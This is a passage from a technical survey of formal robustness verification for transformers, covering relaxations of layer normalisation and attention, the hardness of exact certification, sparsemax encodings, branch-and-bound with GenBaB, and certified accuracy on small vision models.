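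The third test isolates the feed-forward block, so it doesn't compare that block's losses with attention losses in the same network. A grid can also miss the true minimum, which would make the slack look slightly larger than it is. Still, the tests show that score correlation and conflicts between rows can each add about as much slack as the softmax relaxation.

### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation adds another loss of the same kind. For a vector $x$ of length $d$ with mean $\mu$, it computes

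$$z_k=\frac{x_k-\mu}{\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_j (x_j-\mu)^2+\kappa}},$$

where $\kappa$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A trained gain and bias then rescale each entry. Subtracting the mean is linear and causes no slack. The trouble is the division, because the numerator and the denominator depend on the same entries.

If a vector has entries $u$ and $-u$, with $u$ between 1 and 3, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is $u$. Ignoring $\kappa$, the first normalised entry is therefore always 1. A verifier that bounds the numerator and denominator separately can only conclude that this entry lies between 1/3 and 3.

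The bounds get much worse when the interval for $x_k-\mu$ contains zero. Shi and colleagues explain that the linear lower bound on $(x_k-\mu)^2$ is then 0. At larger perturbation radii this happens to many entries at once, so the lower bound on the standard deviation becomes very small and the upper bound on the quotient becomes very large.

A simple inequality puts a ceiling on the damage. The normalised entries sum to zero and their squares sum to at most $d$. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on certified interpretability, use these two facts to prove that

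$$|z_k|\le\sqrt{d-1}.$$

In the two-entry example, the ceiling is 1, which is the exact answer. For vectors of length 768, a common size in standard transformers, it is 27.7. This ceiling on each entry is valid but usually very loose, because the mean square of the entries never exceeds 1.

Most researchers have removed the division instead, as Shi and colleagues did in their sentiment classifiers. On their one-layer model for Yelp reviews, the average certified radius was 0.005 with standard normalisation, 0.043 without the division and 0.040 with no normalisation. With two layers and standard normalisation, the certified radius was 0.013% of the upper limit found by search, compared with 8% without the division.

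Part of this contrast comes from the upper limit, which is the distance to the nearest word that changed the answer. In the one-layer model, this distance was about 20 times as large with standard normalisation as without the division. The embeddings are probably on a larger scale with standard normalisation, since a normalisation step rescales them first. It is therefore fairer to compare each radius with its own upper limit than to compare the radii directly, and on that measure the division reduces the radius even more.

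Verification work on images usually replaces layer normalisation with batch normalisation, whose scaling constants are fixed after training. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) introduced a vision transformer benchmark with this change, and Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 competition still used it. The change makes the network easier to verify but does not improve the relaxation of layer normalisation. A certificate for the altered network does not apply to a vision transformer that keeps layer normalisation.

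### Relaxing a whole attention head at once

Ataei relaxes an entire attention head in one optimisation problem instead of bounding each operation separately. Each token (the vector for one patch or one word) may vary within a ball, an ellipsoid or a box. The relaxation bounds the head's output along a fixed direction, which could be the head's direct contribution to a margin.

The method is a lifted moment relaxation. "Lifting" means adding a new variable for every product of two uncertain quantities. For quantities $x$ and $y$, the verifier works with the matrix

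$$\begin{pmatrix}1&x&y\\ x&X&W\\ y&W&Z\end{pmatrix},$$

where $X$, $W$ and $Z$ stand for $x^2$, $xy$ and $y^2$. Requiring them to equal those products would make the problem non-convex. The relaxation requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, meaning that $v^\top Mv\ge0$ for every vector $v$, where $M$ is the matrix. Every actual input satisfies this condition, so the resulting bound is sound.

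This condition keeps information that separate planes discard. If $x$ and $y$ are always equal, then $W=X$, and positive semidefiniteness implies $X\ge x^2\ge0$. The relaxation therefore cannot assign a negative value to the product of two equal numbers, whereas the planes from the section on products allow the product to be −1.

For an attention head, the list of uncertain quantities includes the changes to all the tokens and all the attention weights. The matrix then includes products of query and key changes, which determine the scores, and products of weights and token changes, which determine the output. The scores and the output are both linear functions of the matrix entries, so the verifier can optimise them together instead of passing intervals from one step to the next.

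For the softmax, the relaxation also uses $t_j$, the logarithm of the attention weight $a_j$. It equals the score minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator. The condition $a_j\ge e^{t_j}$ describes a convex set, called an exponential cone, that modern solvers handle directly. The reverse inequality is not convex, so a chord of the exponential serves as the upper bound on $a_j$. Ataei also requires the weights to sum to one and each to stay within its own interval.

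### What second-order accuracy means

For a small perturbation radius $\rho$, a head's output generally moves by an amount proportional to $\rho$. A certificate is first-order if its slack is at most proportional to $\rho$, and second-order if its slack is at most proportional to $\rho^2$. Halving the radius therefore quarters the bound on a second-order certificate's slack but only halves the output's range.

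In the example with score $t/2$ and value $2t$, where $t$ ranges from $-\rho$ to $\rho$, bounding scores and values separately leaves a slack of about $0.25\rho$, while the output ranges over about $1.75\rho$. The slack remains about one seventh of the output range however small the perturbation is. The joint relaxation gives the exact answer on this example, up to the solver's precision.

Ataei proves that the joint relaxation is second-order accurate for every head. Stated for an upper bound $r$ on the true maximum $p^*$, the result is

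$$r-p^*\ \le\ C+\eta R+\tfrac12\sum_j(\overline a_j-\underline a_j)\,\nu_j.$$

$C$ bounds how much the chords above the exponentials can raise the output. $\eta$ bounds the part of a score that comes from the product of a query change and a key change, and $R$ is half the range of the values. In the last term, each token contributes the width of its weight's interval times the largest change $\nu_j$ in its value. For ball-shaped perturbations, all three terms shrink in proportion to $\rho^2$.

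$C$ also depends on which tokens have slack. When the verifier looks for the largest output, giving extra weight to a token whose value is below the average cannot increase that output, so slack on such tokens adds nothing to $C$, even if their intervals are wide.

Ataei constructs a head with one token moving in a disc, where the relaxation's slack is proportional to $\rho^2$, so no analysis can prove a general order above two. In tests on small synthetic heads, the joint relaxation's slack grew as the radius $\rho$ to a power between 2.00 and 2.02, compared with 0.99 to 1.04 for a simpler method that separates weights from values. Loosening only the joint relaxation's limit on the square of each attention weight reduced the power to between 1.10 and 1.35.

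The guarantee is useful mainly when the score intervals are narrow. When scores can vary by about one unit and several tokens have similar scores, the bound can be as large as the output's range. This agrees with Ataei's hardness results for attention heads whose tokens vary within boxes.

### A sum of maxima instead of a joint maximum

Ataei also proves a lower limit on the slack of methods that relax one operation at a time. The theorem concerns the remainder of a function, which is what is left after subtracting the function's value and its linear part at the original input. Consider

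$$f(x,y)=(x+y)^2+(x-y)^2,\qquad -1\le x\le1,\quad -1\le y\le1.$$

The function $f=(x+y)^2+(x-y)^2$, with $x$ and $y$ each between −1 and 1, expands to $2x^2+2y^2$, so its maximum is 4. A step-by-step verifier bounds each square from above by a line. Since $x+y$ ranges from −2 to 2 and its square is 4 at both ends, any such line is at least 4 at the midpoint. The same is true for $x-y$. Both midpoints occur at $x=y=0$, where the two lines add up to at least 8, so the verifier's upper bound on $f$ is at least 8, whatever the slopes.

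The original input is the midpoint of every operation's input range, so each operation adds its own excess there. The verifier adds up the separate maxima, although the operations may never reach them at the same input. Ataei calls this a second-order counterpart of the 2019 convex barrier.

Tuning the slopes of the lines does not remove the effect. For one layer of operations, the lower limit holds for every choice of slopes. For several layers, its leading term stays the same if the slopes approach the true derivatives as the radius shrinks.

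When the perturbations form a ball and the operations are squares added with positive weights, the overestimate is a factor of at least the effective rank. The effective rank is the sum of the combined quadratic function's eigenvalues divided by the largest one, and it measures how many directions contribute substantially. For the variance inside layer normalisation, the effective rank is $d-1$, or 767 for vectors of length 768.

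The size of the overestimate depends heavily on the shape of the perturbation. If each entry of the vector can instead move independently by up to ε (an ε-box), the true maximum of the variance term is ε² for even $d$, and bounding the squares separately gives just under 4ε². The overestimation factor drops from 767 to less than 4. The sum-of-maxima argument still applies to an ε-box, but the factor of 767 does not.

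### Tests on GPT-2

Ataei tested the certificate on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, using five sentences of 19 to 22 tokens. Each token a head reads could move within a ball whose radius was a fixed percentage of the length of that token's vector. The direction of interest was the head's original output.

The comparison with CROWN and α-CROWN covered all 144 heads at an early position in each sentence, where each head attends to five tokens. Both baselines used the softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues. The table gives the median slack as a percentage of the output's range.

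| Token supplying the query | Radius, % of token length | CROWN | α-CROWN | Joint relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.39 |
| fixed | 1 | 11.3 | 9.0 | 2.2 |
| fixed | 2 | 25.5 | 19.9 | 4.8 |
| varying | 0.1 | 8.3 | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| varying | 0.5 | 63.6 | 52.7 | 4.8 |
| varying | 1 | 217 | 172 | 9.8 |

Ataei could compute the exact worst case for a fixed query, so those percentages measure the slack directly. When the query varies, the comparison uses the most extreme output that a local search found, so the true slack may be smaller.

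The joint relaxation was tighter in all 5,760 cases, and at least twice as tight in 96% of them. CROWN and α-CROWN typically had four to twenty times as much slack. Varying the number of α-CROWN steps from 20 to 500 changed the median ratio by less than 0.1%, so insufficient tuning does not explain the gap.

CROWN's slack also shrank roughly as the square of the radius with a fixed query, and slightly faster with a varying one, although Ataei's theory guarantees second-order accuracy only for the joint relaxation. CROWN's disadvantage on these heads was therefore a larger constant factor. The theorem about sums of maxima does not strictly explain that factor, because it covers only remainders and a head's output also has a linear part.

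A further experiment tested the theorem directly on the remainder of a whole GPT-2 layer, including its feed-forward block, as read by a head in the next layer. The theory predicted that separate bounds would overestimate this remainder by a median factor of 140. At the two smaller radii, CROWN's bound was between 1.26 and 2.34 times the predicted sum of separate maxima, and the predicted and actual looseness of the cases had a rank correlation of 0.98.

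The effective rank accounted for a median factor of 11. Most of the rest arose because terms of opposite sign did not cancel and because the two factors of a product changed most at different inputs. The feed-forward activation and the products of weights and values made up 79% to 92% of the predicted sum. These ratios apply only to the remainder. The linear part usually dominates at small radii, so CROWN's bound on the whole layer would be looser by a much smaller factor.

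The joint relaxation also weakened as perturbations grew. In a larger set of tests with up to 13 tokens, its slack was within 10% of the output's range in every case at a radius of 0.1%, but in only 37% of cases at 1% and 24% at 2%. GPT-2's scores are very sensitive, and at a radius of 1% the upper limit on the most uncertain attention weight was typically about 14 times its lower limit. On one sentence, splitting the score intervals cut the median slack at 1% from 8.7% to 2.0% of the range, with up to 24 solver runs per head.

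This accuracy takes much more computing time. CROWN took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per case and α-CROWN less than a second, while the joint relaxation took a median of 22 seconds with five tokens and 382 seconds with 13. The solver's approximate optimum can also fall below the true maximum. Ataei corrects for this with a separate bound that remains valid when the solution is inexact, plus an allowance for rounding. Ataei describes the allowance as generous but not a fully rigorous proof.

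Each of these certificates covers a single head, so none of them establishes that a model's answer is stable. Adding up certificates for several heads would again lose precision by combining worst cases that cannot occur together. The single-head tests also perturb tokens after layer normalisation, so they omit the imprecision from relaxing that step, and they limit perturbations to balls instead of the ε-box common for images.

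Ataei reports no tests on vision transformers, but the problem size is easy to estimate for a first-layer head without normalisation. A digit image with 784 pixels and 16 patches needs a matrix with about 800 rows, slightly fewer than the smallest GPT-2 case. A CIFAR-10 image with 64 patches needs more than 3,100 rows, compared with about 2,500 in the largest GPT-2 case. The verifier would also have to solve a separate problem for each rival class.

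## Exact verification and branch and bound

All the certificates so far leave some slack. Exact verification and branch and bound can remove some or all of it, but either can take far more computation than a single relaxation.

### Why a varying query makes the problem hard

Ataei proves that exact certification is NP-hard when a query and a key both vary within boxes. The proof encodes the maximum cut problem in an attention head with only two patches. The maximum cut problem is to divide the points of a graph into two groups so that as many connections as possible run between them. No known algorithm solves it quickly on every graph.

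In the construction, the key has one coordinate for each point of the graph, and the query has two for each connection. All coordinates range from −1 to 1. A key coordinate of 1 puts a point in one group, and −1 puts it in the other. For each connection, the weight matrices subtract one endpoint's coordinate from the other's. The difference is 2 or −2 if the connection runs between the groups and 0 if it doesn't, and the query coordinates can make every nonzero difference add to the attention score. After scaling, the highest possible score equals the largest share of connections that can run between the two groups.

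The other score in the row is always 0 and the two values are 1 and 0, so a score of $s$ gives an output of $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Dividing a triangle's corners into two groups cuts at most two of its three connections, so the score is at most 2/3 and the output at most 0.661. Cutting all three would give an output of 0.731. A verifier that can determine whether the output ever reaches 0.7 can therefore determine whether all three connections can be cut, and the same argument works for graphs of any size.

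The values are fixed and the softmax has only two scores, so the difficulty must come from the product of query and key. If the query were fixed, the score would be linear in the key, and the sign of each key coordinate's coefficient would determine the best choice for that coordinate. When both vary, the best key depends on the query and vice versa. Two patches are enough to cause this difficulty because the number of combinations grows with the number of coordinates.

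The construction is also why Ataei could rule out close approximations when scores can vary by one or two units. A polynomial-time method accurate to 1/200 of the output's range would approximate the maximum cut to within a ratio better than 16/17, which is NP-hard to do.

These theorems concern worst-case heads, and trained heads may be easier. They also depend on the shape of the perturbation. If the two patches vary in balls around zero and the values are fixed, a standard matrix calculation gives the highest score. Ataei leaves open how hard the problem is for balls when there are more keys or the values vary. The hardness results do apply to the ε-box, which is the usual choice for images.

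### An exact method for a fixed query

When the query is fixed, each patch's score and value depend only on that patch. Write $h_j$ for the amount patch $j$ would contribute to the margin if it received all the attention. To check whether the head's contribution can fall to some number $\lambda$, multiply through by the softmax denominator:

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{s_j}h_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}\le\lambda\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j-\lambda)\le 0.$$

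Each term on the right involves one patch, so the verifier can minimise the terms separately and add the results. If the total is positive, the contribution is always above $\lambda$. The total falls as $\lambda$ rises and reaches zero when $\lambda$ equals the contribution's exact minimum. Bisection finds this minimum to any desired accuracy.

Minimising one term is also quick. The possible pairs of score and value for a patch fill a polygon, because both are linear in the patch's pixels. A patch of 4 by 4 colour pixels has 48 inputs, so its polygon has at most 96 corners. The minimum lies at a corner or at an easily computed point on an edge. On GPT-2, where the perturbations were balls and the pairs filled ellipses instead of polygons, an exact solution took a median of 0.13 seconds per head.

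This result covers a complete but very simple image classifier that has one layer with a single head, no normalisation and no feed-forward block, and classifies from the class token. The class token's query is fixed in the first layer, so the method gives the exact smallest margin for each rival class. With a second head, the terms no longer separate because the same pixels affect both heads. Adding the two heads' exact minima still gives a valid certificate, but it may be loose because the minima may occur at different images.

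Ataei also gives an exact method for a varying query when each token has an explicit list of possible replacements, such as the synonyms of a word. The verifier tries every candidate for the query and solves a fixed-query problem each time. This would not help much with images. Even if each of the 48 values in a patch could only stay the same, rise one step or fall one step, the list for that patch would have about $8\times10^{22}$ entries.

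### Exactness and the exponential function

One can in principle verify a ReLU network by trying every combination of active and inactive neurons and solving a linear program for each. This takes exponential time but always gives an answer. No such finite procedure is available for networks with exponentials. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that verification of networks with sigmoid or tanh activations is decidable only if an algorithm exists that can decide the truth of any statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparison and the exponential function. Alfred Tarski asked in the 1950s whether such an algorithm exists, and the question was still open in 2023.

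An earlier paper on neural controllers, *Verisig* (2018), showed that such a procedure exists for sigmoid networks if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true. Neither result is about softmax, but in a row with two scores, each attention weight is the sigmoid of the difference between them, so exact verification of attention faces the same obstacle.

The obstacle has little practical effect because it disappears once the verifier is allowed a small error. Isac and colleagues cite an earlier result that bounding a network's output to within a tolerance is NP-complete for both sigmoid and ReLU networks. The tolerance matters only for images whose smallest margin is almost zero.

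In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied a different question, whether any input sequence makes a transformer give a chosen output. If the sequence can have any length, no algorithm can answer this for every transformer in a class that theorists commonly study. With a limit on the length, the problem is decidable but still NP-complete, or harder when the limit is written in binary. An image classifier has a fixed number of patches and a robustness check covers only a small box of inputs, so the undecidability result does not apply.

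### Replacing softmax with sparsemax

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, avoided the exponential by changing the network. Their transformers use sparsemax, which turns scores into weights by subtracting a threshold $\tau$ and replacing negative results with zero:

$$a_j=\max(s_j-\tau,\,0),\qquad \tau \text{ chosen so that } \sum_j a_j=1.$$

For scores of 0.5 and 0, sparsemax gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25, while softmax gives 0.62 and 0.38. For scores of 1 and 0, sparsemax gives exactly 1 and 0, while softmax gives 0.73 and 0.27. Once we know which sparsemax weights are above zero, $\tau$ and all the weights are linear functions of the scores. Sparsemax therefore consists of finitely many linear pieces, as ReLU does.

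The verifier uses binary variables to choose the piece. One set sorts the scores and another marks which weights are positive. The products of queries and keys and of weights and values remain as quadratic constraints, so the result is a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program, which the researchers gave to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser. The program searches for the nearest input that the network misclassifies instead of testing one perturbation radius.

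Their networks used driving records, not images, to predict whether and when a car would leave its lane. Each input had 14 measurements at each of ten moments within one second. The verified transformer had one layer with two heads of dimension 4, and its layer normalisation did not divide by the standard deviation. Only the measurements at the last moment could change. Even so, the program had about 4,000 linear constraints, 700 quadratic ones and 2,500 binary variables.

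On five test cases, a plain version of the program took 2,367 seconds on average, with a time limit of about an hour. Using tighter intervals for the attention weights and searching a small region around the original input first, then expanding it in steps, cut the average to 223 seconds. The search starts small because the nearest misclassified input is often close to the original.

Liao and colleagues then compared the transformer with a feed-forward network of similar size. The transformer was more accurate (98.31% against 97.46%) but no more robust. The nearest misclassified point was farther away for the transformer on 26 of 60 inputs and for the feed-forward network on 32, with two ties. A second test used five networks of each kind and 20 inputs per network, and allowed changes to the input whose absolute values summed to at most 0.01. The feed-forward networks were robust in all 100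 cases and the transformers in 69.

The method has no relaxation slack, so this difference means that these transformers were actually less robust. But the networks had only about 1,600 neurons and did a single task, so the finding may not carry over to image classifiers.

The encoding would be difficult to scale. Sorting $K$ scores takes $K^2$ binary variables, and a head has $K$ rows of scores if every patch attends to every other, so each head needs $K^3$. Sorting alone takes 2,000 binary variables for ten time steps and two heads, and would take 262,144 per head for 64 patches.

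The method also cannot verify a softmax network exactly. The exponential is curved everywhere, so no finite set of linear pieces reproduces it. Approximating it with many short pieces and allowing for the error would again be a relaxation. A proof about a sparsemax network also doesn't apply to a softmax network with the same weights, because the two can give different answers. Replacing softmax with sparsemax did little harm to accuracy on the driving data. With the same form of normalisation, the one-layer softmax transformer reached 97.95%, slightly less than the sparsemax version.

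### Branch and bound on a vision transformer

Branch and bound can keep the softmax. GenBaB, the 2024 method of Shi and colleagues, works on any network that linear bound propagation can handle. It begins with an ordinary certificate from α-CROWN. If that certificate is not positive, GenBaB takes an intermediate value that feeds a nonlinear step, such as one coordinate of a query, and splits its interval in two. Each half defines a case, which covers the images for which the value lies in that half. Every image belongs to at least one case, so positive certificates for both prove that the classifier is robust.

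Splitting tightens the bound in the example from the section on attention scores, the product of two equal numbers. If $x$ and $y$ are equal and lie between −1 and 1, their product is never negative, but the relaxation allows −1. Splitting $x$ at 0 gives one case with $x$ between 0 and 1 and $y$ still between −1 and 1, where the lower planes are $-x$ and $x+y-1$. Two thirds of the first plus one third of the second is $(y-x-1)/3$, which equals −1/3 when $x=y$, so the relaxed product can't be lower than that. The other case gives the same bound, so one split removes two thirds of the gap between −1 and the true minimum of 0.

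Splitting $y$ at 0 as well removes the rest. If both numbers are positive, one of the planes is 0. If $x$ is positive and $y$ is negative, the plane $-x$ still looks too low, but the verifier can add $y$ to it. The lower bound stays valid because $y\le0$, so adding $y$ can only lower it. The bound becomes $-x+y$, which is 0. The remaining two cases work the same way. In general, the verifier adds such conditions with multipliers, which it tunes to raise the certificate.

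Two splits gave four cases, and $k$ splits can give up to $2^k$, so the verifier has to choose them well. Computing a new certificate for every possible split would take too long, so GenBaB estimates the results. During the first pass, it stores linear bounds on each intermediate value in terms of the pixels. To assess a split, it updates only the nonlinear steps that directly use the value being split, then uses the stored bounds to write the result in terms of the pixels. An older rule for ReLU networks stops earlier and discards part of the linear bound.

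GenBaB must also choose where to split. For a ReLU, 0 is the only sensible point, because the function is linear on either side. For other functions, GenBaB picks the point that minimises the total area or volume between the upper and lower bounds on the two sides of the split. For a single product, this is the middle of the interval. For an exponential, it is closer to the upper end, where the curve bends more. GenBaB computes these points in advance and stores them in a table. This took 746 seconds for a vision transformer and is needed only once per model.

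Shi and colleagues tested both choices on feed-forward networks with four layers of 100 neurons, using 100 difficult CIFAR-10 images for each network. On a network with sine activations, the older rule with splits in the middle certified 9 images. The new rule raised this to 56, and the precomputed split points raised it to 60. On a network with GELU activations, the same three configurations certified 64, 74 and 82 images.

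Ataei found a similar effect when splitting the scores of GPT-2 heads. On 72 heads, always splitting the score with the most slack left a median gap of 2.9% of the output's range, while choosing the score by predicted improvement left 1.3%. However, when the query varies, Ataei's error bound includes a term for the product of query and key changes, and narrowing the score intervals by splitting does not reduce this term.

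After each split, GenBaB computes a certificate for each of the two new cases. To save time, it leaves the intervals of all other intermediate values unchanged. It discards cases with positive certificates and returns the others to a pool for further splitting. The proof is complete when the pool is empty. In the experiments, the program had a limit of 300 seconds per image and returned no verdict if any cases were left at that point. It ran on a single graphics processor and handled many cases at once.

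Finitely many splits can remove all relaxation error from a ReLU network, whereas relaxing a product or an exponential leaves some error however narrow the interval. Finer splits can in principle bring the certified bound arbitrarily close to the smallest margin, but the number of cases may grow too large for any practical time limit.

### Results on four small vision transformers

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on four vision transformers for CIFAR-10 with one or two layers and three or six heads. They trained the models on adversarial examples and verified them, both at a perturbation radius of 1/255. As in their other tests, they counted only images that plain CROWN could not certify and PGD could not successfully attack, up to 100 per model. The number of images left is therefore the most that any sound verifier could be expected to certify.

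| Layers | Heads | Images left | Certified without branching | Certified with ReLU splits only | Certified with all splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 67 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1 | 6 | 92 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2 | 3 | 72 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2 | 6 | 69 | 7 | 55 | 56 |
| Total | | 300 | 22 | 235 | 242 |

Branching raised the number of certified images from 22 to 242. At least 220 images were therefore robust, but a single relaxation was too loose to certify them. DeepT, the zonotope verifier, certified only two of the 300 images.

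The filtering removed images that are easy to certify, which would have counted for both methods, so the contrast looks starker than it would on a full test set. The 1 in the first row does not mean that a single relaxation certifies almost nothing on that model. The filter also left a different set of images for each model, so GenBaB's rates of 90% on the two-layer model with three heads and 73% on the one-layer model with three heads cannot be compared.

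### Is attention the bottleneck?

The column for ReLU splits comes from an ablation, an experiment that disables part of a method to see how much that part contributes. In this ablation, GenBaB could split only the ReLUs in the feed-forward blocks, not the products, exponentials or divisions. It still certified 235 images, so ReLU splits alone gave 213 of the 220 additional certificates, or 97%. Two rules for choosing which ReLU to split gave the same counts on all four models.

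This is good evidence that attention slack did not prevent certification of those 213 images. Splitting a ReLU leaves the intervals around the attention products and the softmax as wide as before, but the certificates still became positive. The result agrees with the grid tests on tiny networks in the previous section, where the feed-forward block left more slack than any single step of attention.

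Attention may still contribute a lot of slack. The certified lower bound only has to be positive, so a large amount of slack can remain in the attention layers even when the verifier certifies an image. Splitting also removes more slack from ReLUs than from products. After a ReLU split, each case is exact at that neuron. Splitting a query coordinate at its midpoint only halves the gap in the products that contain it, and each score also sums many products that the split does not tighten. Even if ReLUs and attention contributed equal slack, a verifier with a 300-second limit would probably gain more from splitting ReLUs.

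An experiment that split only the attention steps would help separate these explanations, but the comparison covers only ReLU splits and all splits together. GenBaB also left 58 images undecided. Some may have counterexamples that PGD missed, and others may be robust but need tighter bounds on attention or more time.

Attention could also become the main obstacle at a radius larger than 1/255, even on the same four models, because the gap around a product grows faster than the gap around a ReLU as intervals widen. Better attention bounds can work as well as branching. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi report that on their attention models, solving the softmax exactly over the score box matched or beat branch-and-bound baselines with a fraction of the computation.

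## What verifiers have certified on one-layer vision models

The certified rates for image classifiers with a single attention layer come mainly from two studies, apart from GenBaB's tests on two one-layer vision transformers. Wei and colleagues tested their softmax bounds on three small digit classifiers in 2023. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi followed in May 2026 with Vertex-CROWN, which they tested on digits, clothing and photographs. Most other work on verifying transformers, including *DeepT* and GaLileo, has focused on text.

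### Digit classifiers with two or four tokens

The 2023 networks apply attention to tokens that each depend on the whole image, rather than to image patches. A fully connected layer with ReLU turns all 784 pixels into a list of 16, 144 or 256 numbers, which the network divides into two or four tokens, so each attention row has only two or four scores. One multi-head attention layer follows, and a final matrix turns its output into ten class scores. The networks have no residual connection, normalisation or feed-forward block after the attention.

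Wei and colleagues trained the three networks on adversarial examples, then tried to certify the first 500 MNIST test images at radii of 4/256, 5/256 and 6/256. The table gives percentages of all 500 images. In each pair, the first figure is for linear bounds at every step of the softmax, and the second is for tangents to the log-sum-exp bounds, in the variant that measures every score relative to the largest one.

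| Network | Tokens | Heads | Accuracy | Certified at 4/256 | Certified at 5/256 | Certified at 6/256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | 2 of length 8 | 2 | 89.2% | 74.0% → 84.0% | 67.8% → 81.2% | 61.2% → 76.4% |
| medium | 4 of length 36 | 3 | 98.2% | 60.0% → 84.6% | 30.0% → 71.6% | 11.0% → 46.0% |
| large | 4 of length 64 | 4 | 99.0% | 42.0% → 70.8% | 13.0% → 41.2% | 1.6% → 11.6% |

The accuracies are presumably for the same 500 images, since the paper's appendix gives slightly different ones for the test set (90.25%, 97.41% and 98.28%).

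Each pair compares two softmax bounds on the same network and images, so the whole improvement is due to the bound. For the small network at 4/256, the better bound leaves a narrow range for true robust accuracy, from 84.0% to 89.2%. For the large network at 6/256, the range is 11.6% to 99.0%. An attack would have lowered the upper limits, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

The different softmax bounds also certified different images, so running several of them can help. The size of this benefit is unclear because at least one set of the paper's figures is wrong. According to the paper's text, the best single bound certified 2,572 of the 4,500 combinations of network, radius and image, and all four bounds together certified 2,628. But the percentages in the table imply 2,837 certificates for the best bound alone.

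### Patches and a linear classifier

The simplest image models of Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi divide an image of a digit into 16 or 49 patches, pass the patches through an attention layer and apply a linear classifier to the result. Nothing nonlinear follows the attention, so the margin is a sum of products, each an attention weight multiplied by a linear function of the pixels. Vertex-CROWN needs the margin in this form, and writing it this way loses no precision.

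The baseline is ordinary CROWN, as implemented in the auto_LiRPA library. Vertex-CROWN uses the same library to bound the attention scores, then solves the softmax exactly over the score box. Both methods limit pixel values to between 0 and 1, so a black pixel can only become brighter. Because most pixels in a digit image are black, the set of permitted images is much smaller than the full ε-box.

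Some of the models distinguish only the digits 0 and 1, and others classify all ten digits. Each kind includes three networks with 16 patches and two with 49. The evaluation used correctly classified test images, up to 1,000 for each two-class network with 16 patches and up to 500 for each of the others. The certified rates below are shares of these images, and the last two columns give the average certificate.

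| Classes | Patches | Clean accuracy | ε | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN | Average, CROWN | Average, Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 99.2% | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 16 | 99.2% | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% | −8.3 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 16 | 99.2% | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% | −74.5 | −2.1 |
| 2 | 49 | 99.3% | 0.02 | 84.0% | 97.2% | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 49 | 99.3% | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% | −3.4 | 4.9 |
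| 10 | 16 | 87.5% | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% | −8.9 | −2.9 |
| 10 | 16 | 87.5% | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% | −30.8 | −7.4 |

On the two-class models with 16 patches, at a radius of 0.03, Vertex-CROWN certified 77.8% of the tested images and CROWN certified 20.3%. At least 57.5% of the images were therefore robust even though CROWN could not prove it, so most of CROWN's failures in this case were due to the method rather than the models.

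The gain varied a lot between training runs. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi resampled the runs to get an interval around each average gain, but with only two or three runs, the ends of the interval are in effect the smallest and largest gains. These are 39.2 and 67.4 percentage points for 16 patches at a radius of 0.03, and 32.6 and 59.4 points for 49 patches. The gain was large in every run, but there were too few runs to estimate the averages precisely.

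CROWN is also a fairly weak baseline for the softmax. The image results include no comparison with the log-sum-exp bounds of Wei and colleagues, which had already done much better on digit classifiers than step-by-step linear bounds. On synthetic attention problems with four tokens, the log-sum-exp bounds certified 12.8%, a reimplementation of GaLileo 16.5% and Vertex-Softmax 18.0%. The gain over the best earlier softmax bounds would therefore probably be smaller than 57.5 points.

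The models with 49 patches had higher certified rates than those with 16, so longer attention rows don't necessarily make certification harder. In the synthetic tests, the share that Vertex-Softmax certified at a radius of 0.02 did fall as rows got longer, from 18.0% with four tokens to 0.7% with 16 and zero with 32 or more. But between four tokens and 128, the average margin under the best attack also fell, from 0.25 to 0.01, while the gap between certificate and attack grew only from 0.46 to 0.54. About three quarters of the fall in the average certificate therefore came from smaller margins under attack, and the rest from the wider gap.

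### From two classes to ten

The verifier has to prove one margin positive when there are two classes and nine when there are ten, and a single failure leaves the image uncertified. If it succeeded on each rival class 90% of the time and the failures were independent, it would certify 39% of images in the ten-class case. Failures on the same image tend to coincide, so the extra classes probably reduce the certified share by less than this.

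The ten-class task is also harder than separating 0 from 1, because the model has to distinguish similar digits such as 4 and 9. Clean accuracy falls from 99.2% on two classes to 87.5% on ten, and many of the correct answers probably have small margins even before any perturbation. At a radius of 0.02, Vertex-CROWN certified only 12.9% of images on the ten-class models, though this was almost four times CROWN's 3.3%. At 0.03, Vertex-CROWN certified 1.2%.

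The published results for ten-class digit models with attention do not include accuracy under attack, so these low rates do not show that the models are fragile. The 87.1% of correctly classified images that were uncertified at a radius of 0.02 could be robust, fragile or a mixture.

Results from other digit classifiers suggest that the trained model matters at least as much as the softmax bound. At a radius of 5/256 (about 0.02), certified accuracy was 41.2% for the largest network of Wei and colleagues and 81.2% for the smallest. The ten-class patch model was certified on 12.9% of the images it classified correctly, or about 11% of all images. The softmax bound cannot explain the patch model's lower figure, because Vertex-Softmax is never looser than the log-sum-exp bounds on the same score box. The 2023 networks of Wei and colleagues had far fewer tokens and were adversarially trained,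 and either difference could have made the other bounds tighter or the network more robust.

An ordinary feed-forward network was also easier to certify. At the same radius, the fast dual method in Salman and colleagues' 2019 experiments certified about 65% of all digit images for a network without adversarial training. This is consistent with attention being harder to verify, but the models differ in too many ways for a precise comparison.

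### A full block and the hybrid verifier

For a full transformer block, Vertex-CROWN must also account for the residual connection and the feed-forward part. It first uses CROWN on everything after the attention layer to bound the margin against rival class $t$:

$$m_t(x)\ \ge\ \beta_t+\sum_i \gamma_{ti}\cdot h_i^+(x).$$

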